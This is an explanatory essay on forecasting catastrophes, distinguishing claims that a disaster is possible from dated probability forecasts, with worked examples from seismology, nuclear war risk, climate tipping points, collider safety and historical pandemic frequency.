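# Judging whether a catastrophe is possible and forecasting when it will happen

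## What it means to call a catastrophe possible and what it means to date it

Catastrophe forecasting is the attempt to judge whether, how often and when a rare and very harmful event will occur. Seismologists do it for earthquakes, epidemiologists for pandemics, safety engineers for industrial accidents, and a newer group of researchers for the arrival of advanced AI. Their methods differ, but all of them must distinguish possibility claims from dated forecasts. A possibility claim is the claim that a given kind of event can happen, with no date attached. A dated forecast is a probability that the event will happen within a stated period. Seismologists are entirely confident that the San Andreas fault in California will produce another large earthquake, but they cannot say in which year.

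### Four claims about one danger

There are two other claims between "it can happen" and "it will happen by 2040", and in everyday talk about a danger, people tend to move from one claim to the next without distinguishing them.

| Claim | What supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One past case, or a mechanism whose every step works | Proof that a necessary step cannot occur |
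| It will happen eventually | Reasons to think the danger will persist and will not fade away | An argument that the danger ends or fades fast enough; no quiet spell will do |
| It has a certain yearly chance | A count of past events over a known stretch of time, or a measured physical rate | A long record with far more or far fewer events than the rate implies |
| It will happen in a named period | A yearly rate, plus reasons to think it holds (or rises) in that period | The end of the period, if the claim was flat; a run of similar forecasts, if it was a probability |

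Claims that a catastrophe is possible can rarely be refuted cleanly. One exception is the claim that a magnitude-10 earthquake could happen. The US Geological Survey says it cannot, because an earthquake's size depends on the length of the fault that slips, and no known fault is long enough. This refutation depends on how completely and accurately faults have been mapped.

No observation can count decisively against the claim that a catastrophe will happen "eventually", because however long the quiet lasts, it could still happen later. Such a claim may also give people little to act on. According to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?*, it is true but useless to say that a very active fault will one day produce a large earthquake, because people can do almost nothing with the information.

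Estimating a yearly chance takes more work. According to the USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities...*, most long-term earthquake probabilities come from the average rate of past events. Where a fault has no recorded earthquakes, seismologists estimate how fast its two sides slip past each other and how many years they take to accumulate the slip of one large earthquake. If they assume the rate of earthquakes stays constant, they can calculate the chance over any period. The result is still hard to test, because a 20% chance by 2040 is compatible with either outcome. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable requires applying a scoring rule to many such forecasts.

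In a 1960 address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow mixed most of these claims together. He began with what engineering made possible: plutonium is relatively easy to make, and a dozen or more states could arm themselves in perhaps six years. He then appealed to "statistical truth" to claim that if enough states make enough bombs, some will eventually blow up through accident, folly or madness. A little later he added a date, calling it a certainty that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". But being 99% sure of an event within ten years requires a yearly chance of about 37%, and the speech contains no estimate of a yearly chance. No bomb went off outside a test in the decade that followed. Snow has a partial excuse, since his forecast assumed no agreement on tests,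 and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground ones.

### Hazard, survival and arrival

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, has exact terms for these ideas. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* defines them using deaths and marriages as examples, but the mathematics applies to any event. Let T be the wait until the event, in years from now.

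- The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per year that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. In symbols, λ(t) is the limit of Pr(t ≤ T < t + dt | T ≥ t) / dt as dt shrinks to zero.
- The survival probability S(t) = Pr(T ≥ t) is the chance that the event has not happened by time t.
- The arrival distribution F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the curve giving, for each date, the probability that the event has happened by then.

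Any one of the hazard rate λ(t), the probability density f(t) of an arrival at time t, and the probability S(t) of reaching t without the event determines the other two. The hazard rate is λ(t) = f(t)/S(t), which is also the rate at which −log S(t) grows. Adding up the hazard from now until t gives the accumulated hazard, Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx, and S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)).

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war on the order of 1% a year, within a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in t years is 0.99ᵗ. It therefore has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, 63% within a hundred and 99% within five hundred, so it is almost certain to happen eventually.

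Even if a forecaster knows the rate exactly, the date is very uncertain. The median wait is 69 years, and the middle 80% of waits runs from about 10 years to about 229. The most likely single year is the coming one, at 1%. Year 50 has a 0.6% chance and year 100 has 0.4%, because the event can happen then only if it hasn't happened earlier. The most likely decade is likewise the next one, with about a 10% chance. Across Hellman's range of rates, the median wait varies from 23 years to 231.

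A constant hazard also makes the process memoryless, so the time since the last event carries no information about the time to the next. After 69 years without an event, the median wait is still 69 years, and the event is never "overdue". Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, show why this is the worst case for forecasting a date. For a process of repeated events with hazard λ and average rate m, the most that knowledge of past events can add to a forecast, measured as information per unit of time, is the average of λ log(λ/m). That quantity is zero when the hazard is constant and positive for every process whose hazard varies. Dates become easier to forecast only to the extent that the hazard varies and forecasters can observe the variation.

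### Splitting "whether" from "when"

Some events never happen at all. Rodríguez's example is marriage: the proportion of people still single falls with age but does not fall to zero. Write p = 1 − S(∞) for the eventual probability, the chance that the event ever happens, and G(t) for the distribution of dates among the cases in which it does. Then

F(t) = p × G(t).

The probability that the event has happened by a given date is p, the probability that it ever happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens by that date if it ever does. With a constant 1% yearly hazard, p is 1 and the only uncertainty is when the event will happen. If a forecaster instead gives even odds that the danger is real, and a 1% yearly chance if it is, p is 0.5 and the chance within a hundred years drops from 63% to 32%. This forecaster has no median date, meaning no year by which the event is more likely than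 not to have happened, because the cumulative probability approaches 50% but never reaches it.

The probability of a catastrophe by a given date doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is about whether it can happen and how much is about when. One person might think the event is certain to happen eventually and has a 1% chance of happening each year, which makes a 9.6% chance over the next ten years. Another might think there is a 9.6% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, the event will happen within the decade. Their ten-year forecasts are the same, but if the decade passes without the event, the second person should conclude that the danger was never real, while the first has learned almost nothing.

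### How little a quiet record shows

The fact that a catastrophe has not happened yet, which people often cite in response to warnings, is weak evidence against a small yearly risk. Forty years without the catastrophe have a probability of 67% if the yearly chance is 1%, compared with 100% if the catastrophe is impossible. Someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses should, after those forty years, still give a 40% probability to the hypothesis that the yearly chance is 1%. At that yearly chance, the probability of no catastrophe falls below 5% only after about 300 years.

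A long period without a catastrophe rules out high annual rates. If the chance of catastrophe were a constant 7% a year, the chance of seventy years without one would be well under 1%. Such a record can therefore cut a high estimate of the risk while barely changing a lower but still worrying one, and it does not affect the claim that a catastrophe is possible. Rodríguez argues more generally that when an event has not occurred, an observer may be unable to tell whether it ever will.

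### From possible to inevitable

A quiet period cannot show that an event is impossible, but this does not mean that a possible event must happen given enough time. The best-known argument that it must concerns nuclear war. Hellman's 1980s essay *Nuclear War* compares deterrence to Russian roulette. With a six-chambered revolver, the player dies soon. With 600 chambers and one pull a day, the player may last several years, but adding chambers only delays the death. In Hellman's account, every small war, false alert and stray missile is another pull of the trigger. Hellman concludes that, over a century, these small chances together make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

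The arithmetic is right for a constant hazard. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an essay from an Australian policy journal, objects to the assumption of independent pulls. Human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next: nuclear war was less likely in 1963, just after the Cuban missile crisis, precisely because it had been more likely in 1962. (The essay is less careful with its own sums. It has a 1% chance per 40 years growing to 99% after 8,000 years; the correct figure is 87%.)

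Since S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), the survival probability goes to zero only if the accumulated hazard Λ(t) grows without limit. If the hazard falls fast enough, it adds up to a finite total, and the event may never happen even though its chance is above zero every year. The Strategist's essay quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's chance is 80% of the previous year's, the chances sum to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5%, for all time. Halving the chance every year from 1% gives a total of 2%, which refutes the common argument that catastrophe is inevitable because even halving the risk every year never brings it to zero.

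A falling yearly chance of war does not by itself keep the eventual probability below 1, however. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) works out the general case. If the yearly chance falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability stays below 1 whatever the starting point. With no reduction, or with a proportional reduction that itself shrinks at a constant rate, the yearly chance levels off above zero and the eventual probability goes to 1. If the cuts in Garwin's example stopped after twenty years, the yearly chance would stay at about 0.01%. War would again be certain in the long run, but the median wait would be some 5,600 years, so its inevitability would be of no practical interest.

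So the disagreement is about whether the yearly chance stays above some minimum greater than zero. Garwin's sum proves that a possible catastrophe need not be inevitable. It does not show that the real risk is 5%, since nobody has shown that governments cut the danger by a fifth every year, and the crisis of 1962 shows that the danger can also rise suddenly. Hellman's conclusion is explicitly about the "present course". In the same essay, Hellman proposes reducing each of the small probabilities, which would make little sense if the outcome were fixed.

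### Prediction and forecast in seismology

Seismologists have official terms for the difference between knowing that an earthquake can happen and knowing when it will. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in April 2009, the Italian government asked the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting what science could offer. The commission's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) defines a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a particular region, time window and magnitude range. A forecast gives a probability, greater than zero and less than one, that such an earthquake will occur. The USGS uses "forecast" more narrowly, mainly for aftershocks, and calls the long-term figures "probabilities", but both are forecasts in the commission's sense.

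A prediction amounts to an alarm, so it fails if the alarm is false or if an earthquake comes without one. An official can turn any forecast into a prediction by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold. If the probability is always low, no threshold works well. In the 1% example, an alarm raised every year is false 99 times in 100, and never raising one misses every event. The short-term probability of a large earthquake can rise by orders of magnitude and still typically stay below 1% a day, so the commission recommended publishing the probabilities themselves.

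Before the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy had a decent forecast but no valid prediction. A national hazard model published in 2004 had rated the area as one of the country's most dangerous, so by that measure the earthquake was no surprise. In the weeks before it, a resident of the city issued predictions based on radon gas measurements. At least two were false alarms, and the commission found no evidence of a valid prediction of the main shock.

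The USGS requires a prediction to state the date and time, the place and the magnitude, and says no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Leaving any of the three vague makes success easy. For example, there will always be a magnitude-4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days. Seismologists hoped to make more precise predictions and tried at Parkfield, California. By the time of a seven-week debate in the journal *Nature* in 1999, as Zhuang and Sornette recount, the argument was moving from whether earthquakes can be predicted to how predictable they are and how to measure that. The simplest long-term models give no dates and assume that earthquakes occur at random times, independently of earlier ones. In its 2009 summary, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting calls these models the most important forecasting tools for civil protection, because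 building codes depend on them. To design a wall, an engineer needs to know roughly how often earthquakes will occur and how strong they will be, but not when the next one will happen.

In a recent Japanese case, researchers identified where an earthquake was likely to begin, but not when. In *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin*, Nanjo, Rundle and colleagues (2026) tracked the proportion of small to large earthquakes along a fault zone in Kyushu, which falls as stress rises. After a destructive sequence in 2016, it fell in only one stretch, and in 2019 members of the team named that stretch, in print and at a press conference, as the most likely starting point of the next rupture. On 28 July 2026 a magnitude-7.1 earthquake began 2.9 kilometres outside the edge of the area they had mapped, at a depth of 16 kilometres and inside the stressed volume of rock.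 The official assessment had given the central part of the fault zone, where it struck, a chance of up to 6% in 30 years, and the southern part up to 16%. The earthquake doesn't prove either figure wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Nanjo and colleagues grant that one earthquake cannot show how well their method works. They also make no claim about timing. The earthquake came seven years after they named the stretch, and their measure doesn't indicate when the next rupture will come, or whether it will.

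## How to show that a kind of catastrophe is possible

"Possible" has two meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about catastrophes. An event is epistemically possible if the available evidence does not rule it out. It is physically possible if the laws of nature and the actual circumstances allow it, whether or not anyone knows that they do. Something can be epistemically possible without being physically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of gold, which has atomic number 79. Nothing with atomic number 78 could be gold, but chemists could not rule out 78 until they had done the right investigations. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about the lengths of faults cannot rule out a magnitude-10 earthquake, while a seismologist can.

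A danger is real only if it is physically possible, but people can judge that only from what they know. According to Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calling an event really possible means claiming that it is consistent with present knowledge and that this knowledge includes everything anyone could know about the event. People can rarely justify the second claim, and how close they can come to justifying it depends on the kind of evidence they have.

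### What each kind of evidence proves

The strongest evidence that a kind of catastrophe is possible is that it has happened before. This proves it was possible at the time without relying on a theory, and it can even expose a fault in one. For example, the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, has collapsed in the past. According to Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), climate models from about 2010 could simulate a collapse this century only if about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as the amount that, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. Anyone who relied on those models alone would probably have underrated the danger. A past instance is weaker evidence if conditions have changed since. Victorian London's cholera epidemics are poor evidence that such epidemics are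 possible in London now that it has modern sewers.

The next best evidence is a smaller instance of the same mechanism. People know that a dam can burst because dams like it have burst. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, defends the view that people learn what a thing could do from what similar things have done, and examines which possibility claims cannot be known this way. With catastrophes, the difficulty is usually size. Small earthquakes, for example, do not show that a magnitude-10 earthquake can happen. A forecaster also needs an argument that nothing stops the mechanism from growing that large.

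Experimenters can produce an event in a laboratory that has not yet happened in nature, but under conditions they have chosen. In 2012 a team led by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam reported that H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, after the team had modified the virus and passed it repeatedly from animal to animal. None of the ferrets infected through the air died. The experiment showed that the virus can acquire the ability to spread this way among mammals, but not whether the same mutations would arise in the wild or whether the virus would then spread between people.

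When nothing like the catastrophe has happened, even on a small scale, the case that it is possible has to rest on a worked-out mechanism, and one wrong step is enough to invalidate that case. Katzav's *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023) describes one such case, marine ice-cliff instability in Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice sheet behind them. If warming destroys the shelves, it exposes tall ice cliffs, which may collapse and expose more cliffs, so that the retreat sustains itself. In 2016 the climate scientists DeConto and Pollard added this mechanism to a three-dimensional ice model and concluded that Antarctica had the potential to add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The highest estimate without the mechanism had been 0.45 metres. They called their results possible behaviour, not predictions.

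Their model assumed that cliffs more than about 90 metres high collapse, a threshold that came from studies of static cliffs. In 2019 Clerc and colleagues studied what happens when the supporting shelf disappears gradually. They estimated from the collapse of the Larsen B shelf that the loss takes days to weeks, and calculated that at that speed only cliffs taller than about 540 metres fail. By 2020 reviewers were calling the existence of the mechanism controversial. The critics weakened the evidence that ice cliffs can collapse in this way enough to reopen the question, although nobody has shown that they cannot.

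Scientists also disagree about how realistic a model must be before its output counts as evidence of possibility. In 1980 Imbrie and Imbrie published a two-equation model of the ice ages, with four parameters fitted to the historical record. It predicted another 23,000 years of cooling. In 1993 Saltzman and colleagues used a four-variable model in which the ice-age cycle stops if carbon dioxide stays at recent levels. Both teams presented these results as facts about their models and did not say what the climate could do. According to Katzav, researchers did not accept that emissions might delay the next ice age until they had models that represented, at least crudely, the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice sheets and their interactions.

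The weakest evidence that a catastrophe is possible is the absence of any known barrier to it. This establishes only epistemic possibility, meaning that nothing we know rules the catastrophe out. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who suspects that a neighbour of the same age has hacked an offline Minecraft world and plays in it at night while the computer is off. The child can't rule this out, but only because the child knows so little about hacking. If planners took every such possibility seriously, they would have far too many to consider, and most would not be real possibilities.

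*Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* defends a more generous rule, "modal falsificationism", which keeps a scenario in the range of possibilities until someone shows it to be impossible. It criticises the third report of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, for implicitly admitting only scenarios that someone had shown to be possible, and suggests that the main job of climate models may be to foresee surprises like the ozone hole. A strict standard of proof will miss such surprises. The sensible compromise is to use unrefuted scenarios to decide what to research, but to ask for a mechanism or an instance before spending heavily on protection. The lack of a known barrier to a scenario is also stronger evidence that it is possible once competent people have looked hard for one.

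### Reporting model results as possibilities

Even a good model may support only the claim that something can happen. Climate scientists commonly infer more than that from an ensemble, a collection of models from different research groups. They treat the spread of the results as a rough measure of uncertainty and agreement between models as a guide to likelihood. Some philosophers of science think they should report possibilities instead. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's division of foresight into certainty, risk (where probabilities are available) and uncertainty (where only possibilities are), and argues that nobody can make reliable probabilistic forecasts of the global climate.

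Katzav argues for the same conclusion, starting from how ensembles of climate models come about. Each group builds the best model it can, and nobody designs the collection to cover the range of what might be true. The models share assumptions, so their agreement may reflect those assumptions and not the climate. Correcting for this is hard. To find out how much a known error distorts a forecast, scientists need to calculate how the climate would behave without the error, and the models are their main tool for doing that. As a result, nobody can measure how unreliable the resulting probabilities are.

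Degrees of possibility avoid part of this problem because they do not accumulate. In possibility theory, each claim has a degree of possibility Π from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the degree for "A or B" is the larger of the two:

Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

Degrees of possibility don't add up the way probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes do. If every model in an ensemble shows that a certain rise in sea level is fully possible, their agreement doesn't make it any likelier. Katzav also objects that a low probability hides the difference between a well-understood rare event and a poorly understood one. Scientists can give a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 a low probability because they know such eruptions are rare. The evidence for a large contribution from collapsing ice cliffs is thin and contradictory, so scientists who gave it a low probability would be claiming knowledge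 that nobody has. Katzav would call such a contribution a partial possibility, worth researching but not yet clearly worth acting on.

Betz and Katzav disagree about what it takes to show that an event is possible. Betz requires the event to be consistent with everything scientists know. Climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, so a model run alone does not meet this requirement. Katzav replies that no study can check a result against all relevant knowledge, and requires only that scientists do not know that the event won't happen and that it is consistent with approximately correct knowledge of the circumstances, laws and mechanisms at work. Katzav's standard is more workable, since Betz's would leave scientists with almost nothing to report, but it is vague about how close to correct a model must be.

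The main critic of the whole approach is Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*. Dethier points out that all scientific models contain falsehoods. For example, astronomers who treat planets as points get the planets' velocities right, even though this makes the densities badly wrong. Climate models going back to the 1970s have predicted fairly well how temperature responds to greenhouse gases. Scientists also use models to work out how much of past warming is due to human activity, by matching observed changes to the pattern each cause would produce. If models showed only what is possible, these studies could show only that humans have possibly warmed the planet.

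Dethier's objection about extremes matters most for catastrophes. Even if models were random draws from the true distribution, scientists would need fourteen of them for a 50% chance of including an outcome from the most extreme 5%. The ensembles studied around 2010 covered the extremes less well than that, so a list of possibilities taken from their output would tend to leave out the worst cases. A probability curve at least has tails, and scientists can widen them. Katzav answers that possibilists can bring in knowledge from outside the models, and that a wider curve doesn't help when all the models share the same error.

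Dethier and Katzav disagree less than they seem to. Dethier claims that model results support probabilities in at least some cases, and Katzav claims that they typically don't. Dethier has the stronger case for global temperature, where the models have a long and good record. That record doesn't justify probabilities for ice cliffs or the Atlantic circulation, where the models share large errors whose effects nobody can calculate. A probability that collapsing ice cliffs will add a metre to sea level by 2100 is a dated forecast, but the science currently supports only a disputed claim that this is possible. Planners who need a number can still ask experts for one, but it will be the experts' judgement rather than a model result.

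### Showing that a risk is negligible

The opposite task is to show that a catastrophe cannot happen, or that its chance is too small to matter. Usually someone calculates a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

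P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Some leading physicists of the 1930s concluded that useful nuclear energy was impossible. If the report had concluded the same about the catastrophe, the risk from a flawed argument would still be one in a million.

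The same correction would turn a calculated risk of 10% into 9.99%, so it matters only for very small risks. It also depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

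Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The model may also be too narrow, even if the theory is adequate.

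On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel, which contributed much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers' predicted range covered only uncertainty about the reactions they had thought of.

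How often do scientific arguments fail? Ord and colleagues collected what evidence there was, all of it from 2008 or earlier:

- Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations. From this the authors guess that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is reasonable for risk analysts.
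- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

None of these figures measures how often a physicist's safety argument is wrong in a way that matters. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Still, the evidence makes one in a thousand a plausible guess for P(not A) and one in a billion very hard to believe.

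### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders. Critics had worried that high-energy collisions might create a black hole, tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, or produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. The standard reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars have survived.

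For an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, physicists used a version of this reply to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a real flaw in the safety case that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

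The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was better constructed. Giddings and Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that did harm. If stable, neutral black holes were possible, either they would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument still applies if the one before it is wrong. If the three were independent and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

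Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report insufficient. They supposed that the experiment's benefits could justify at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster then had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously wrong, the probability of disaster given that the argument is wrong, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

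This is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in the safety report would not by itself make a disaster at all likely. For strange matter to destroy the Earth, it would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, colliders would have to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and the clumps would have to react readily enough with ordinary matter to grow. These conditions are all speculative and would all have to hold, so it is easy to argue for a figure well below 0.15%. Someone still has to make that argument, because the report's calculation doesn't provide it. The collider began smashing protons together in 2009 and no disaster followed, but that would almost certainly have been the outcome even if the risk had been one in a million.

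One objection to the general argument is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That holds for ordinary risks, but a calculated risk of one in a billion leaves almost no room for a lower one. Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

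They advise having other people repeat the calculation, looking for independent arguments, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, though this is possible only where such accidents exist.

### Size, date and rate

A proof that a catastrophe is possible shows only that the probability that it will ever happen is above zero. The yearly chance could still be one in ten or one in a trillion.

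Knowing how a catastrophe could happen is not enough to predict its size, date or frequency. Everyone at Castle Bravo knew that the device could explode, but its designers were still wrong about the yield by a factor of two to four. If ice cliffs do collapse in the way DeConto and Pollard supposed, the date of the first metre of sea-level rise depends on how fast a cliff of a given height retreats, which reviewers in 2020 still found unclear. Understanding how a supervolcano erupts is also not enough to work out how often it will. Geologists know that such eruptions are rare because they have found the traces of so few.

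## Estimating a yearly rate from past events, with pandemics as the case

Epidemics leave better records than supervolcanoes. From the 17th century on, public records in many parts of the world include counts of the dead, so researchers can estimate how often severe epidemics happen without a theory of how they start. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses four centuries of records to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic as severe as the 1918–20 influenza. Their 2023 correction cut the estimate by more than half.

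### From 395 epidemics to a yearly chance

The team collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had dates and death counts for 182. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the other 105 only the dates are known. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease so that each entry is a separate epidemic. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics, and they left out epidemics still under way, such as HIV.

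They first gave each epidemic an intensity,

i = s / (d × N),

where s is the number of deaths, d the duration in years and N the world's population at the start. The influenza of 1918–20 killed 20 to 100 million people. With a commonly used figure of 32 million, its intensity was 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. COVID-19, by mid-2021, had an intensity of 0.33. The measure allows comparisons between a plague of the 1600s and a modern pandemic, although it halves the score of an epidemic that takes twice as long to kill the same number of people.

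Next they fitted a curve to the intensities, a generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians often use for extremes such as floods. With their fitted numbers, the proportion of outbreaks that reach at least intensity i is

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

The 0.38 is the proportion of outbreaks above a threshold of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, which is about 8,000 deaths a year in today's world. Based on historical accounts, the researchers assumed that the 105 epidemics without death counts fell below this threshold. By the formula, 2.6% of outbreaks are at least as intense as COVID-19, and 0.35%, or about one in 285, are at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic.

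This curve has a heavy tail: very large epidemics are rare but far from negligible. At high intensities, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. An exponential curve that agreed with this one at the threshold and at COVID-19's intensity would put fewer than one outbreak in a billion billion at the level of the 1918 flu. A forecaster who had data only on small and middling epidemics, and who chose the exponential curve, would have judged a pandemic like the one in 1918 practically impossible.

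The tail is so heavy that the fitted curve has no finite average. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it depends mostly on the few largest events, and a short record may contain none of them. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) fitted another heavy-tailed curve to influenza alone and estimated an expected toll of about 720,000 deaths a year. Most years have no influenza pandemic, and most of that expected toll comes from rare, severe ones.

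The third step was to let the number of outbreaks vary. Standard methods for estimating extremes assume a constant rate and many events a year. In this record, no year has more than 12 outbreaks, and the yearly number varies ninefold over time. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the shape of the intensity curve fixed for all four centuries and took the number of outbreaks from the record, 20 years at a time.

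Finally they combined the two. In a year with n outbreaks, the chance that all of them stay below intensity i is (1 − H(i))ⁿ, provided their intensities are independent. Averaging this over the 20 years and subtracting from one gives

yearly chance = 1 − average of (1 − H(i))ⁿ.

For very intense epidemics, this is almost the same as H(i) multiplied by the average number of outbreaks a year. The full record has 395 outbreaks in about 345 years, or 1.14 a year. Multiplying that by 0.35% gives a yearly chance of 0.40% for an epidemic as intense as 1918, or one in about 250 years. The standard constant-rate method gives 235 years. The authors object to such a figure because it assumes a constant rate, but the number of outbreaks has varied widely over the centuries.

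### From a recurrence time to a lifetime

The recurrence time T, the average wait between events of at least a given size, is one divided by the yearly chance. If that chance stays constant, the chance of at least one event in N years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

Marani and colleagues applied this to a COVID-19 without lockdowns, contact tracing or quarantine. Modelling for some countries suggested that deaths could then have been up to eight times as high, which gives an intensity of 2.63. Their 2021 recurrence time for that intensity was 209 years, and for a lifetime of 100 years they calculated

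1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 0.38.

Dividing 100 by 209 gives 0.48, the expected number of such events in a century. The chance of at least one is lower than 48%, because some centuries would have two or more.

### The correction of March 2023

The journal published the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) in March of that year. The authors also posted revised code with their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), with a note that it "corrects an error". The corrected paper by Marani and colleagues has these figures:

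| Estimate | 2021 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence time of 1918's intensity, at today's rate | 400 years | 879 years |
| 95% interval for that time | 332–489 years | 730–1,081 years |
| Recurrence time of the same intensity, at the rate around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| Yearly chance of 1918's intensity, range since 1600 | 0.27–1.9% | 0.11–0.89% |
| Recurrence time of COVID-19's actual intensity | 59 years | 129 years |
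| Recurrence time of COVID-19 without countermeasures | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of the last in 100 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if outbreaks become three times as frequent | 76% | 44% |

The probability in the lifetime example is now 1 − (1 − 1/523)^100 = 0.17, or 17%, although the summary box on the corrected paper's first page still gives the old 38%. By the same formula, the correction lowers the estimated chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 one in a hundred years from 22% to 11%.

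Correcting the program error changed the estimated rate, but not the conclusion that an epidemic of that intensity is possible, because one has already happened. The tail of the distribution was also still heavy, with the same exponent. Someone deciding whether such pandemics deserve any preparation could therefore ignore the correction, but an insurer who had set premiums by the 2021 figures would have charged about twice what they should have.

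The corrected recurrence time is also far outside the original 95% interval. To get that interval, the authors randomly changed each historical intensity by up to 50% and refitted the curve 10,000 times. The interval therefore accounted only for errors in the historical records. It left out the chance of a mistake in the calculation, which Ord and colleagues argue should be included.

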